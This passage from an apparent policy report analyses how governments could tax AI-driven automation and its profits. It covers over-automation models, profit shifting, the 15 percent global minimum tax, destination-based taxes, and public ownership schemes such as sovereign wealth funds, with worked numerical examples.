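The government could also reduce the tax bias toward automation by cutting taxes on labor. Dynan and colleagues note that abolishing payroll taxes would lower the cost of employing people by roughly 15 percent, but would weaken the idea that workers have earned their Social Security. It would also give up about a third of current federal revenue. The revenue loss would shrink as total wages fell, and so would the harm from the bias, because a tax on labor does little damage when hardly anyone works.

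### Layoffs that cost other firms their customers

Firms might automate too much even if taxes were perfect, because the workers they lay off are also customers. *The AI Layoff Trap* models an industry of identical firms that each choose what share of their tasks, α, to give to AI. Automating a task saves the firm s but costs the industry ℓ in sales, shared equally among N firms. Each further task is harder to automate, at a rate k. A firm acting alone automates until

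α = (s − ℓ/N) / k

while the firms' combined profit is highest at

α = (s − ℓ) / k

With the paper's illustrative numbers, a person does a task for $100 and AI does it for $30, so the saving s is $70. The laid-off worker recovers 30 percent of the lost pay and would have spent half of the remaining $70 on the industry's products, so the industry's lost sales ℓ are $35. With seven firms, the one that automates the task loses $5 of those sales and its rivals together lose $30. If k is $100, each firm automates 65 percent of its tasks. Automation then adds about $160 to each firm's profit per 100 tasks, compared with about $610 if all seven stopped at 35 percent. But a firm that stopped at 35 percent while its rivals went on to 65 would be about $290 worse off per 100 tasks than if no firm had automated.

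A proportional profit tax leaves this choice unchanged. When 65 percent of tasks are automated, automating one more saves the firm $70, loses it $5 in sales and costs $65 to integrate. The tax reduces all three amounts by the same proportion, so the firm still breaks even at 65 percent. A charge of $30 per automated task, equal to the sales its rivals lose, would make the firm stop at 35 percent. Equal cash payments to everyone would raise sales but wouldn't change the point where firms stop.

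The paper's claim that owners gain from the automation tax holds only if the government returns enough of the revenue to firms. The tax raises $1,050 for every 100 tasks a firm started with, and firms gain only if they get at least $600 of that back. If all the revenue went to retraining, owners would lose at first.

### How much the layoff model can bear

Competition causes the problem in this model, because a single firm would bear the whole $35 loss and choose to automate less. But the example assumes that workers spend half their income on one industry's products. In a real economy, most of the lost sales would hit other industries, and even a monopolist would ignore those losses. So, according to the paper, a model with many industries would probably show a larger problem.

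The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. If they spent half, the seven firms would automate 61 percent of their tasks instead of 65. A bigger difficulty is that firms in the model always sell everything they make, so lost spending lowers prices, which benefits buyers with other income. The paper's measure of the loss leaves out this benefit. Counting it would weaken the case for the tax, while giving weight to the laid-off workers' lost pay would strengthen it.

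The claim that only an automation tax can fix the problem also depends on laid-off workers recovering less than their old pay. If they recovered all of it, through insurance or new jobs, the problem would vanish. If their new jobs paid better than the old ones, firms would automate too little and the right policy would be a subsidy.

The model also has no central bank. CBO estimates that an extra $1 of demand raises output by $1.15 over a year but only $0.50 over two years, because the Federal Reserve reacts when interest rates are well above zero. The Fed could similarly cut rates to offset part of a fall in spending. But AI layoffs might be harder to offset than an ordinary recession. Dynan and colleagues warn that if the gains from AI go to rich people who save heavily, demand could persistently fall short of what the economy can produce.

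The model predicts that profits will fall in competitive industries as mass layoffs spread. Economists could test this, but according to the paper, displacement hasn't reached the necessary scale. If wages dropped close to the cost of AI, firms would save almost nothing by automating, so the incentive to over-automate would disappear, but workers would be much poorer.

### Workers who can't borrow

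Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi's *Inefficient Automation* (2025), the closest precedent for *The AI Layoff Trap*, identifies a different problem that would arise even with a single firm. Workers who lose their jobs need time to move into new ones, and many can't borrow to cover the gap. A firm that can borrow at 4 percent will spend $100 on automation this year to gain $105 next year. A laid-off worker behind on the rent might give up $130 next year for $100 now. The firm ignores the worker's greater need for money now and automates too fast, so a tax that delays automation while workers find new jobs can be worthwhile.

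Supporting those workers directly would address the cause. Dynan and colleagues describe an American program for people who lost jobs to foreign trade. It paid workers aged 50 and over half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, so someone who went from $50,000 to $40,000 received $5,000 a year. Studies found that it raised employment, but Congress let it lapse, and nobody laid off after June 2022 qualifies. To run a similar program for AI, a government would have to decide which layoffs AI had caused, or cover everyone. Where a government can't deliver such support quickly, the argument for slowing automation is stronger.

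### Steering research toward tools that help workers

A tax on existing machines comes after companies have chosen what to invent. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that research on automation can crowd out research on tools that make workers more valuable. A government might then want to redirect research even if its taxes on labor and capital were right.

Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz develop this idea in *Steering Technological Progress*, proposing taxes, subsidies and other policies to favor inventions that raise demand for labor. One difficulty is that the same tool can make one worker more productive and replace others. Software that lets one engineer do the work of five, for example, may put the other four out of work.

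Korinek and Stiglitz also find that steering stops working once AI has heavily devalued labor. Suppose an invention makes a person twice as productive as an AI system that does the same work. If an hour of the AI's work costs $20, the person can earn up to $40 an hour. If it costs 20 cents, the person can earn at most 40 cents, which hardly justifies paying for the research.

### Slowing automation or paying for its effects

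Gordon and Patel point out that slowing AI and raising money from it "pull in opposite directions." The table shows the effects of different taxes in the seven-firm example, per 100 tasks. It includes the wage taxes, at a 25.5 percent rate, that the government loses when people are laid off, and leaves out taxes on profits.

| Tax per automated task | Tasks automated | Revenue from the tax | Wage taxes lost | Net effect on the budget |
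|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 65 | $0 | $1,160 | −$1,160 |
| $10 | 55 | $550 | $982 | −$432 |
| $30 | 35 | $1,050 | $625 | +$425 |
| $50 | 15 | $750 | $268 | +$482 |
| $65 | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The third column shows the conflict, since a $65 tax saves every job but raises no revenue. The conflict is milder in the last column, because people who keep their jobs keep paying tax. The $50 tax raises less than the $30 tax but leaves the budget slightly better off.

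If AI did a task for $10 instead of $30, firms facing a $30 tax on each automated task would automate 55 tasks instead of 35, and the tax would raise $1,650. As AI got cheaper, the tax would protect fewer jobs and raise more money each year, until firms had automated everything they could.

A tax on AI would raise limited revenue today. Michel cites an optimistic forecast of $1.4 trillion in AI spending next year. A 10 percent tax on all of it would raise $140 billion if spending didn't fall, about 8 percent of what payroll taxes bring in. The general reform of capital taxes that Gordon and Patel prefer could also help pay for retraining and support for people who lose their jobs. But it would do little to slow automation, so a government that wanted to give workers more time to adjust would still need a separate tax.

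## Capital flight and profit shifting

A tax that slows automation in one country may move the work to machines in another. Owners can escape a national tax by moving abroad themselves or by moving assets such as data centers there, which economists call capital flight. They can also report profit in a low-tax country without moving anything, which is profit shifting. Better rules for assigning profit to countries can stop profit shifting, but accounting rules won't keep a company from building its next data center abroad.

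### Why small countries shouldn't tax mobile capital

As in the earlier open-economy example, a small country that taxes mobile capital where the capital is used (source taxation) ends up taxing its own workers and landowners. It would do better to tax them directly and keep the capital in the country.

Competition for capital also holds down tax rates in countries that would all prefer higher ones. Suppose governments care only about revenue. If the elasticity of the world's capital stock is 0.5, the Saez-Stantcheva formula gives a best worldwide rate of 67 percent. A single country also loses capital to its neighbors, so its own elasticity might be 5, and its revenue would then peak at 17 percent. If every country charges 17 percent, no capital moves between them, because no country has a lower rate. If they all charged 67 percent, they would collect two and a half times as much, even with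 37 percent less capital in the world, but any one of them could then gain by undercutting the others.

Rents tied to a place are the exception, because a government can tax most of them without driving capital away. Suppose a $38 billion data center would earn 10 percent a year in most places but 12 percent beside a dam with spare power. The government there can take nearly all of the extra $760 million a year before the company would build elsewhere.

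### What ties a data center to a place

A data center needs land, chips and a lot of electricity. The United States restricts exports of its most advanced AI chips to some countries, so a company can't always build wherever taxes are lowest. Once the center is running, though, it can serve customers almost anywhere. Being close to customers shortens delays, which matters more for a voice assistant than for drafting a legal memo.

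These needs give a host government some room to tax. A one-gigawatt center running at full power uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour would cost it about $88 million a year. That is a large sum for a state budget, but only about 2 percent of the $3.8 billion a year that investors would need for a 10 percent return on $38 billion. Faivre and Cen report that Virginia lawmakers approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centers' electricity use, and that Ohio and Utah have moved to limit their data center incentives or attach conditions to them. They also warn that such taxes could lead companies to look for low-tax places, including abroad.

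Host governments may have less bargaining power than the scarcity of good sites suggests. Plowgian, Pepper and colleagues (2026), tax advisers at KPMG, observe in *No Need to Reboot* that countries and states compete hard for data centers, so companies can choose among many locations. They expect landowners to capture much of the value of a good site by charging more for it, and the company to keep the rest. If they are right, a tax on land values would collect this rent better than a tax on the data center's profit.

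### How much do investors and rich people move?

In 2003 the economists Ruud de Mooij and Sjef Ederveen compared 25 studies and found that raising a country's corporate tax rate by one percentage point typically reduced foreign direct investment there by about 3.3 percent. But foreign direct investment includes takeovers of existing companies and money passing through shell companies, so the figure is a poor guide to how many factories move.

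AI hardware might respond to a new tax faster than factories because it wears out and goes out of date quickly. If it loses 30 percent of its value a year, the rate in Albrecht's example, only 17 percent of today's value is left after five years. A company that dislikes the tax can leave its existing chips in place and buy their replacements for a site abroad. The government would collect good revenue for a few years and might wrongly conclude that the tax was harmless.

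Most rich people do not move. Cristobal Young and colleagues found in 13 years of tax records that about 2.4 percent of Americans earning over $1 million moved to another state each year, compared with 2.9 percent of the whole population. Katrine Jakobsen and colleagues found that in Sweden and Denmark, a one-percentage-point rise in the top wealth tax rate reduced the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2 percent in the long run. A country that raised its rate from 2 to 3 percent and lost 2 percent of its taxable wealth would still collect 47 percent more from the tax, compared with 50 percent more if it lost none.

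Billionaires seem more willing to move. Enrico Moretti and Daniel Wilson followed the 400 richest Americans after 2001, when a change in federal law made state estate taxes an extra cost. About a fifth of those living in states with an estate tax later moved to states without one. Moretti and Wilson still estimated that the tax brought most states more money than they lost in income tax from people who left.

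These averages are less reassuring if AI wealth belongs to very few people. The revenue lost when 2 percent of 10,000 taxpayers leave is predictable, but a tax on ten founders could lose half its revenue if the richest one left. A national government can make leaving more expensive than a state can. The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, and it taxes wealthy people who give up citizenship on their gains as if they had sold all their assets.

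### Moving the profit and nothing else

Suppose a company makes $80 million in annual profit in a country with a 25 percent corporate tax, so it owes $20 million. It then transfers its AI model to an affiliate in a country with a 5 percent tax and pays the affiliate a royalty of $75 million a year. The royalty is deductible, so only $5 million of profit remains taxable in the first country, where the company's customers and staff are. The company owes $1.25 million there, and the affiliate owes $3.75 million in the low-tax country. Their combined tax is $5 million instead of $20 million, although the business operates as before.

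Tax law requires affiliates to charge each other what unrelated companies would charge. That price is easy to check for steel but hard to check for an AI model, because the model's value lies in its weights, the numbers that training produces, and the leading labs rarely sell those. In the International Monetary Fund paper *Taxing Cross-Border Services*, Hebous, Crowley and colleagues (2026) note that reliable comparisons are often scarce for services and intangible assets. They also report that trade between related companies made up 49 percent of American imports of digitally deliverable services in 2023, and 54 percent of exports.

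International trade figures show signs of the same practice. Seven countries through which companies route computer services, including Ireland, supplied nearly 29 percent of the world's recorded imports of these services in 2023, up from about 21 percent in 2005. In some of the seven, local labor and capital produce only 24 to 38 percent of the value of information technology exports, compared with at least 85 percent elsewhere.

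A country that hosts a data center can't tax much of the profit it generates. Plowgian and colleagues say the affiliate that owns a data center typically earns a return based on its costs, because other parts of the group decide what to build and bear the main risks. Suppose a center costs $8 billion a year to run, including wear on the chips, and sells services worth $12 billion. With a markup of 8 percent on costs, the host country can tax $640 million of profit. The other $3.36 billion goes to whichever affiliate owns the model. At a 25 percent tax rate, the host collects $160 million, compared with $1 billion if it could tax the full profit.

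The customers' country usually can't tax a foreign AI company's profit, because tax treaties let a country tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a lasting physical presence there. Plowgian and colleagues think that renting computing power from a local data center doesn't count as presence unless the company owns or leases the servers or its staff control the site. They also argue that a customer who pays for answers from a model is buying a service, not licensing the model, so the treaty articles that let some countries tax royalties don't apply. Some governments already dispute this. The case for treating the payment as a royalty is stronger when an AI developer gives its weights to a cloud company to run.

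Plowgian and colleagues at KPMG conclude that existing rules tax AI profit roughly where the investment and productive work took place. The law professor Jeremy Bearer-Friend told Bloomberg Government that the corporate income tax has already failed for large multinationals. The KPMG view is persuasive for a developer that keeps its models in the country where its engineers work, but less so for one that can assign its models to an affiliate elsewhere.

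### How much profit do companies shift?

Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated that multinationals shifted offshore 36 percent of the profits they earned outside their home countries in 2015, or a little over $600 billion. That was about 5 percent of all corporate profit. Windfall Trust, a nonprofit concerned with AI's economic effects, gives a misleading version of this estimate, saying that companies shift around 40 percent of global corporate profits offshore.

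The estimate comes from comparing companies' profits with the wages they pay. In most countries, foreign-owned companies report about as much profit per dollar of pay as local ones. In tax havens, foreign-owned companies report several times as much as local ones, and the estimate treats the excess as shifted profit. Critics reply that official data count some of this profit twice, once for the affiliate that earns it and again for the affiliate that owns the first.

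Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* cites estimates that profit shifting loses governments $100 billion to $240 billion in tax a year. Tax Justice Network's *Biggest winners of UN move to make profit shifting obsolete oppose it* (2026) reports a study that puts the gain from ending profit shifting at $394 billion, a figure that deserves some caution because the network campaigns for that change. Even $394 billion is only about 0.3 percent of world output, much too little to replace taxes on wages today, but ending profit shifting would matter far more if capital earned most income.

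The method of detecting profit shifting by comparing profits with wages will also stop working as AI spreads. A highly automated company that reports its profit honestly would show very high profit per dollar of pay, just as a shell company in a tax haven does now.

### The 15 percent minimum tax

In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15 percent for companies with yearly revenue of at least €750 million. If a company's profit in some country is taxed at less than that, a top-up tax makes up the difference. The low-tax country has the first right to collect the top-up, followed by the parent company's home country, and then by other countries where the group operates.

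In January 2026 the countries agreed to exempt groups with American parents from the top-ups that parent countries and third countries collect, on the grounds that US law already taxes foreign profits adequately (Mayer Brown, 2026). The exemption covers financial years that begin in 2026 or later, according to EY's *OECD releases 'side-by-side' arrangement exempting US multinationals* (2026). Grant Thornton notes that the United States is so far the only country on the list of qualifying countries. American companies still owe any top-up that the low-tax country itself charges, according to RSM.

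The table applies these rules to the company with $80 million of profit and a $75 million royalty. The row for an American parent uses the 12.6 percent US tax on foreign profits under the 2025 tax law, less a credit for 90 percent of foreign taxes.

| Tax collected, in $ millions | Country where the company operates | Low-tax country | Parent's country | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No royalty | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
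| Royalty, no minimum tax | 1.25 | 3.75 | 0 | 5 |
| Low-tax country charges the top-up | 1.25 | 11.25 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Parent's country charges it instead | 1.25 | 3.75 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| American parent, no top-up in the low-tax country | 1.25 | 3.75 | 5.6 | 10.6 |

The minimum tax halves the company's gain from shifting profit, but none of the money goes to the country where the company operates. Low-tax countries can benefit most. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect large windfalls. The Irish government expects the top-up tax to raise €5 billion next year and €3 billion a year over the longer term (The Irish Times, *OECD 'top-up' corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year*, 2026). Saudi Arabia will charge its own top-up tax from January 2027 (Ata, *Saudi Arabia to introduce 15% minimum tax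 on multinational companies from 2027*, 2026).

The American exemption gives low-tax countries a reason not to charge the top-up. In the example, an American group pays $12.5 million if the low-tax country charges it and $10.6 million if it doesn't. A low-tax country could compete for American companies by not charging the top-up, though it would give up $7.5 million in revenue. The US tax also applies to foreign profits as a whole, so tax paid in high-tax countries can offset the US tax due on profit in a low-tax one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all American, so the exemption applies to the developers whose profits an AI tax would most need to reach.

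The minimum tax hardly limits competition for data centers. It exempts profit equal to a percentage of a company's payroll and physical assets in each country. That rate will settle at 5 percent, which exempts $1.9 billion a year for a new $38 billion data center. The $640 million of profit in the earlier example is well below that, so the host country could waive the entire $160 million in tax and no other country could charge a top-up. According to Mondaq, the January package also includes a new safe harbor for tax incentives linked to real activity.

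### Taxing producers, owners or customers

Governments can tax capital income where production takes place, where the owners live or where the customers are.

| Where the tax applies | What has to move to avoid it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Where production takes place (source) | The next data center, or only the model's license | Profit that contracts assign to another country |
| Where the owners live (residence) | The owners | Foreign shareholders, and gains on shares that owners haven't sold |
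| Where the customers are (destination) | The customers | Income that owners reinvest |

Source taxation is least effective when model weights are the main asset, because a company can transfer ownership of the weights to a low-tax country by signing a contract. The tax would work better if Growiec and colleagues are right that computing hardware and robots will eventually earn nearly all income. A robot that cleans hospital rooms has to be in the hospital, so its owner can't move it abroad to avoid the tax. The main problem would then be competition between countries for real investment.

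A residence-based tax on capital income still applies when a company moves its model weights abroad, because it depends on where the company's owners live. It suits the United States, where many of the owners live, but raises little elsewhere. If capital earns $90 of every $100 a country produces and foreigners own four fifths of that capital, a 25 percent tax on residents' capital income raises $4.50. The same tax at source would raise $22.50 if the capital stayed in the country.

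Destination taxation is the hardest to avoid because customers rarely move to escape it. Hebous and colleagues conclude that relying more on it would solve many of the problems that digital trade creates for taxation. The most familiar version is a VAT. Economists have also designed a corporate version, the destination-based cash-flow tax, which House Republicans proposed in 2016 and dropped the next year. It exempts exports, allows no deduction for imports, and lets companies deduct investment and wages immediately. In the worked example, the $75 million royalty is an import, so the company can't deduct it and owes the full $20 million again. A company also can't lower the tax by moving production abroad, because the tax depends only on where it sells.

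The only basic difference between a destination-based cash-flow tax and a VAT is that the cash-flow tax allows a deduction for wages. If companies pay no wages, the two taxes are the same, so a country with a VAT would already have the base that the cash-flow tax was meant to create. Neither tax would reach owners who reinvest all their income. To tax these owners, a government would have to return to source or residence taxes, and it would need other governments' help to enforce those taxes.

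### A progressive global corporate tax

Windfall Trust proposes basing that cooperation on the 2021 agreement. The proposal would raise the minimum tax rate for the largest and most profitable multinationals from 15 percent to perhaps 25 percent, above the usual rate in many countries, and let each government set its own rates for smaller companies.

In the worked example, a 25 percent minimum would bring the total tax back to $20 million, so the company would gain nothing from the royalty. Windfall Trust roughly guesses that a 25 percent minimum would raise at least $400 billion in extra revenue a year, compared with the OECD's estimate of $155 billion to $190 billion for the 15 percent rate. The larger number depends on countries applying the tax to American groups, which they have just agreed not to do.

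The proposal would also change Pillar One, a stalled part of the 2021 agreement. Pillar One would let the countries where a large company's customers live tax a quarter of its profit above a 10 percent margin, in proportion to its sales in each country. Windfall Trust would raise that share to as much as half, and argues that this would change who collects the tax but not the total. The total would stay the same only if the countries that gain the right to tax the profit apply the same rate as the countries that lose it.

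Windfall Trust acknowledges that companies might split up to stay below a threshold and that governments find it hard to cooperate when one country's gain is another's loss. A tax based on size also isn't quite a tax on rent, though taxing rent is Windfall Trust's main economic justification for it. A company that earns $100 billion on $1 trillion of capital may be making only the normal return, while one that earns $500 million on $1 billion almost certainly earns a rent but could fall below the threshold. A cash-flow tax with a single rate would avoid this problem and give companies no reason to split up.

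The UN is negotiating a broader tax convention. The Tax Justice Network says it would tax companies where they operate instead of where they declare their profits, and that the EU and the UK oppose the text even though they would gain the most. For AI, the outcome would depend heavily on how the convention measures activity. Plowgian and colleagues cite an estimate that a large data center creates a little over 50 permanent jobs. A formula that divided profit by headcount would therefore give the host country almost nothing, while one based on physical assets would give it a large share and one based on sales would favor the customers' countries.

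### Countries that import their AI

Most countries have no leading AI developer and few residents who own shares in one. Windfall Trust reports that Google pays over 80 percent of its corporate tax in the United States, which generates less than half of its revenue. AI companies could follow the same pattern in many more industries.

Suppose a country's residents buy $2 billion of AI services a year from a foreign company with $100 billion of sales and $40 billion of profit. The table compares what the country could collect, assuming a 25 percent corporate tax rate. The UN's model tax treaty has a clause that would let countries tax payments for automated digital services, at a suggested rate of 3 to 4 percent, but no treaty in force includes it yet.

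| Tax | Revenue |
|---|---|
| Ordinary corporate tax, with no local presence | $0 |
| Pillar One, with a quarter of profit above the margin | $37.5 million |
| Pillar One, with half of it | $75 million |
| UN treaty clause, at 3 percent | $60 million |
| VAT at 20 percent | $400 million |

The VAT raises by far the most revenue, though mostly from residents. Hebous and colleagues report that over 60 countries already make foreign sellers register and collect VAT on digital services or cheap imported goods. A fully effective VAT on all digital services, domestic and foreign, would be worth at most an estimated 12 percent of tax revenue in advanced economies, 3.4 percent in emerging markets and 7.7 percent in low-income countries.

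Some governments have tried to make foreign companies pay through digital services taxes, which take a percentage of large technology firms' local revenue. These raise less than 0.1 percent of tax revenue in most countries that have them, and in Britain five companies paid about 90 percent of the first-year total. According to an official French forecast, consumers would bear about 55 percent of the French tax, businesses using the platforms 40 percent and the targeted companies 5 percent. Google adds a surcharge to advertisers' bills in several of these countries. In theory, a platform with almost no running costs might absorb the whole tax. AI companies pay for chips and electricity with every answer, so they are more likely to pass the tax on.

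Customs duties on electronic transmissions are another option. World Trade Organization members had agreed since 1998 not to charge them, but that agreement lapsed in March 2026. No country has introduced them, and estimates of what they would raise range from 0.01 to 0.33 percent of government revenue.

*Why the U.N. Must Put AI and Data on the Tax Agenda* (Latif 2025) argues that countries in the Global South should have the right to tax some of the profit from AI because they often supply the data and labor that go into it. This is a claim about fairness, and it would need a treaty to have any effect. Pillar One, the closest thing to such a treaty, would cover fewer than 100 companies and less than 2 percent of global profits, as Hebous and colleagues point out. It also depends on reported profit, so a company making a loss, as Anthropic recently did, might owe nothing. In October 2026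 the countries involved asked the OECD for a plan to continue work on taxing the digital economy, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*.

A tax on customers can't make up for their lost income. Suppose residents of an importing country spend $100 billion a year, and a 20 percent VAT on that raises $20 billion. If foreign AI takes over work that paid them $40 billion, and they find no other work, their spending falls to about $60 billion and the VAT raises only $12 billion, even if it covers every sale. Cheaper services would make up part of the loss in living standards, but the country would still have to pay for its imports with something foreigners wanted, such as minerals, food or tourism. Taxes on foreign-owned land, mines and robots within its borders would become more important, because they fall on income that foreigners earn there. Growiec and colleagues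 mention a related proposal to set companies' contributions to a public fund according to their domestic sales, so that a company couldn't reduce what it owed by moving its capital abroad.

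## Public ownership as a substitute for taxes

A government that can't tax a foreign AI company's profit can still buy its shares. Norway's state investment fund owns stakes in NVIDIA and Microsoft, so Norwegians already collect part of the profit from American AI. In the United States, politicians and AI executives spent much of 2026 proposing public stakes in AI companies. Whether such a stake can replace a tax depends mostly on how much the government pays for it.

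### When a stake works like a tax

Suppose an AI company takes in $10 billion after running costs and spends $30 billion on data centers. Under a 10 percent cash-flow tax, which falls only on profits above the normal return, the government refunds a tenth of the $20 billion shortfall, or $2 billion. Someone who owns 10 percent of the company and helps cover the shortfall also puts in $2 billion. If the company later takes in $60 billion and invests $20 billion, the tax office and the shareholder each receive $4 billion. Every year, both get

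s × (revenue − running costs − investment)

where s is the tax rate or the share owned. Dynan and colleagues accordingly describe existing taxes on business income as an implicit ownership position.

Public ownership matches the tax only if the government buys its stake at cost. In the earlier example, a $100 machine returns $150 a year later, and investors require a 10 percent return. The table shows four ways for the government to get half the proceeds, a share worth $68.18 today.

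| How the government gets half | What it pays | Its gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent cash-flow tax | $50 | $18.18 |
| Half the shares, at cost, before the purchase | $50 | $18.18 |
| Half the shares, at market price, afterward | $68.18 | $0 |
| Half the shares, without paying | $0 | $68.18 |

When a government buys listed shares at the market price, the original owners keep all of the rent, and the government on average earns only the normal return on its money. That return may exceed the interest on its debt, but the difference is compensation for risk. Dynan and colleagues call a debt-financed fund a leveraged bet and compare it to what Japan's government has done in recent decades.

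The government raises the most money from existing machines by taking shares without paying for them. But nobody would spend $100 on a new machine if they expected to keep only $68.18.

### Buying early or seizing late

Suppose a share costs $100 because investors think it is equally likely to be worth $160, if AI takes over most work, or $40, if it doesn't. A government that buys a billion shares will gain or lose $60 billion. Its average gain is zero, but it gains when wage tax revenue has collapsed and loses when people are still working and paying those taxes. Korinek and Lockwood recommend public equity partly as insurance of this kind. The government has to buy before anyone knows the outcome, because once AI has taken over most work, the share will already cost $160.

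A public fund would have to be large to insure against the loss of tax revenue. In the earlier rough calculation, a fall in the labor share from 60 to 10 percent lowered taxes on income from 19 to 12.5 percent of GDP. A fund that pays out 4 percent of its value each year would need to be worth about 160 percent of GDP to fill that gap. If its shares had quadrupled in value relative to GDP by then, the government would have had to buy shares worth 40 percent of GDP beforehand, or about $12 trillion for the United States.

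A government that didn't acquire shares early could seize them later. This would be a one-time wealth levy, which Korinek and Lockwood consider impractical because governments can't credibly promise not to repeat it.

### What a shareholder gets that a tax office doesn't

The company in the earlier example, with $80 million of profit, cut its tax from $20 million to $5 million by paying a royalty to an affiliate in a low-tax country. If the government owned a quarter of the parent company, it would still own a quarter of the remaining $75 million, or $18.75 million. Dynan and colleagues point out that companies avoid tax in order to pay their owners more, and here the government is one of the owners. Shares in the local subsidiary wouldn't help, because the royalty would move most of its profit to the affiliate.

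CEPR, a progressive think tank in Washington, would replace the corporate income tax with public share ownership. Each corporation would give the government a stake equal to the intended tax rate, currently 21 percent, in non-voting shares with the same dividends and buybacks as other shares. Owners of a company that pays the full tax today would be about as well off as before, while owners of one that avoids it would lose. The change would also make the corporate tax more like a cash-flow tax. When a company reinvested $100 of profit, the government would give up $21 of dividends and own 21 percent of the investment's earnings.

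The disadvantage of public ownership is that shares, unlike taxes, may not bring in cash. Many young companies pay no dividends, so a fund that needs money has to sell shares, and large sales push the price down.

### Norway and Alaska

Norway's government deposits its oil and gas income in a sovereign wealth fund. Senator Bernie Sanders puts the fund's value at over $2 trillion in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*. A unit of the central bank manages the fund under rules from the finance ministry and invests only abroad, mostly in small stakes in thousands of companies. The government aims to spend no more than the fund's expected return after inflation, about 3 percent of its value a year, and spends the money through the ordinary budget rather than paying it directly to citizens.

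Alaska pays its residents each year from a public fund. The state constitution requires at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties to go into the fund, which a state corporation manages. The state may draw up to 5 percent of the fund's average value each year, and legislators decide how much of the draw goes to residents. The payment was $3,284 per person in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025.

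Both funds began with money from a resource the state already controlled. The Hoover Institution contrasts this with proposals to create public ownership by transferring private companies' shares. A government without oil has to buy its stake or take it from private owners. In *Lead, Own, Share*, Matrice Jacobine suggests adapting several kinds of state fund to invest in AI computing infrastructure, its supply chain and the leading labs.

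### Giving the shares to people

Under universal basic capital, each person holds a claim on productive capital and receives the income from it. Growiec and colleagues describe a proposal by Garman in which large firms would transfer part of their market value to a public fund that issues equal "supershares" to everyone. If the fund held half of all capital, a Gini coefficient of 0.75 for wealth would fall to about 0.38. A 50 percent capital tax paid out equally would do the same for income. However, share payments would grow automatically with the capital stock, while owners could lobby for cash payments to grow more slowly.

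Growiec and colleagues warn that the scheme fails if people can sell their claims. People behind on rent would sell to the rich, and ownership would become concentrated again. Dynan and colleagues describe a strict version, in which people could neither trade nor borrow against their claims and would convert them into a pension in old age. In a looser version, each person would receive shares in an index fund on reaching adulthood and could sell them, perhaps with a penalty. This version would feel more like ownership, but people could lose the money through bad decisions.

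### Taxes paid in shares

The law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *Sharing the Algorithm*, propose a one-time tax that AI companies would pay in newly issued shares. Companies that make no profit, and so owe no income tax, would still have to pay it, as would nonprofits. They consider three forms of payment. A company could hand over the same mix of shares that its investors hold, which is simple but gives the public a stake in its other businesses. It could move its AI business into a separate entity and hand over part of that, but with no outside investors watching, it might manipulate the entity's value. Or the law could define a new kind of share, with set rights to profits and votes. Bearer-Friend and Polcz don't want the government to have a controlling stake.

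They expect lawsuits over a tax paid in shares. In 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* cites as precedent for taxes paid in kind. But if courts decided that taking the shares was eminent domain, the government would have to pay fair market value for them and would gain nothing, as in the third row of the table above.

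The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which Sanders introduced in June, would go further by giving the government half of every company with more than $200 million in annual revenue from AI models, AI data centers, the chips for them or advanced robotics. Companies that also have other businesses would have 90 days to separate them. A fund would hold the shares, and Congress could spend 5 percent of the fund's average value each year on direct payments and services such as health care.

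The tax would apply again whenever a company issued shares, although Sanders calls it one-time. A company that sold $10 billion of new shares would have to give the fund another $10 billion worth. Existing shareholders would gain from the sale only if the company turned the $10 billion into something worth more than $20 billion. The tax would not apply to investment funded from retained profit, so it would fall hardest on young developers that sell shares to pay for computing.

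Windfall clauses, in which AI developers voluntarily promise to share extreme profits, avoid the legal problem. Suppose a company promised 20 percent of any annual profit above 1 percent of world output, which is about $1.2 trillion. NVIDIA, whose operating income is running at about $310 billion a year, would owe nothing. A company that earned $3 trillion would owe $360 billion, about $44 for each person alive. The promise has little expected cost while such profits seem unlikely, so it is easiest to arrange early.

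### How large a stake would have to be

Anthropic closed its first trading day in November 2026 at a value of about $1.75 trillion. A 10 percent public stake would be worth $175 billion, or $510 for each US resident. If a fund held that stake and paid out 4 percent a year, each resident would receive about $20 annually.

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimated in June that the half of the AI industry covered by his bill would be worth $7 trillion (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). The table applies the same 4 percent payout to that stake and others.

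| Holding | Total value | Yearly payment per US resident |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of Anthropic | $175 billion | $20 |
| 5% of the companies the Sanders bill covers | $700 billion | $82 |
| 50% of those companies | $7 trillion | $816 |
| Enough to pay $1,000 a month | $103 trillion | $12,000 |

The last fund would be worth more than three years of American output. Growth could close the gap. If capital earned 20 percent a year and the fund paid out 4 percent, the $816 payment would reach about $12,000 after 18 years. But the fund would pay little to people who lost their jobs before then.

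Cash would be a problem sooner. At the bill's 5 percent rate, the fund would pay out $350 billion a year, or just over $1,000 a person, and the bill rules out any payout that requires the fund to sell shares. Since private investors would own the other half of the companies, the companies would have to distribute $700 billion a year to cover the fund's payout, more than twice NVIDIA's operating income.

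### What the purchase displaces

If the government borrowed $12 trillion to buy shares, federal debt would rise from about 100 to 140 percent of GDP. If it bought existing shares, the money would go to the sellers, not to AI companies. The sellers would probably put much of it into the new government bonds, so the purchase would mainly move risk from investors to taxpayers. Paying for the shares with taxes would use money that could have bought something else. Dynan and colleagues add that official forecasts might include the expected return on shares without adjusting for risk, which would make the budget look healthier than it was.

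CEPR objects that government purchases of shares would raise already inflated prices and let AI billionaires cash out. It puts the stock market at close to 40 times annual earnings, more than twice the long-run average. A government that took shares as tax would avoid this problem, but the payments it promised would still depend on share prices.

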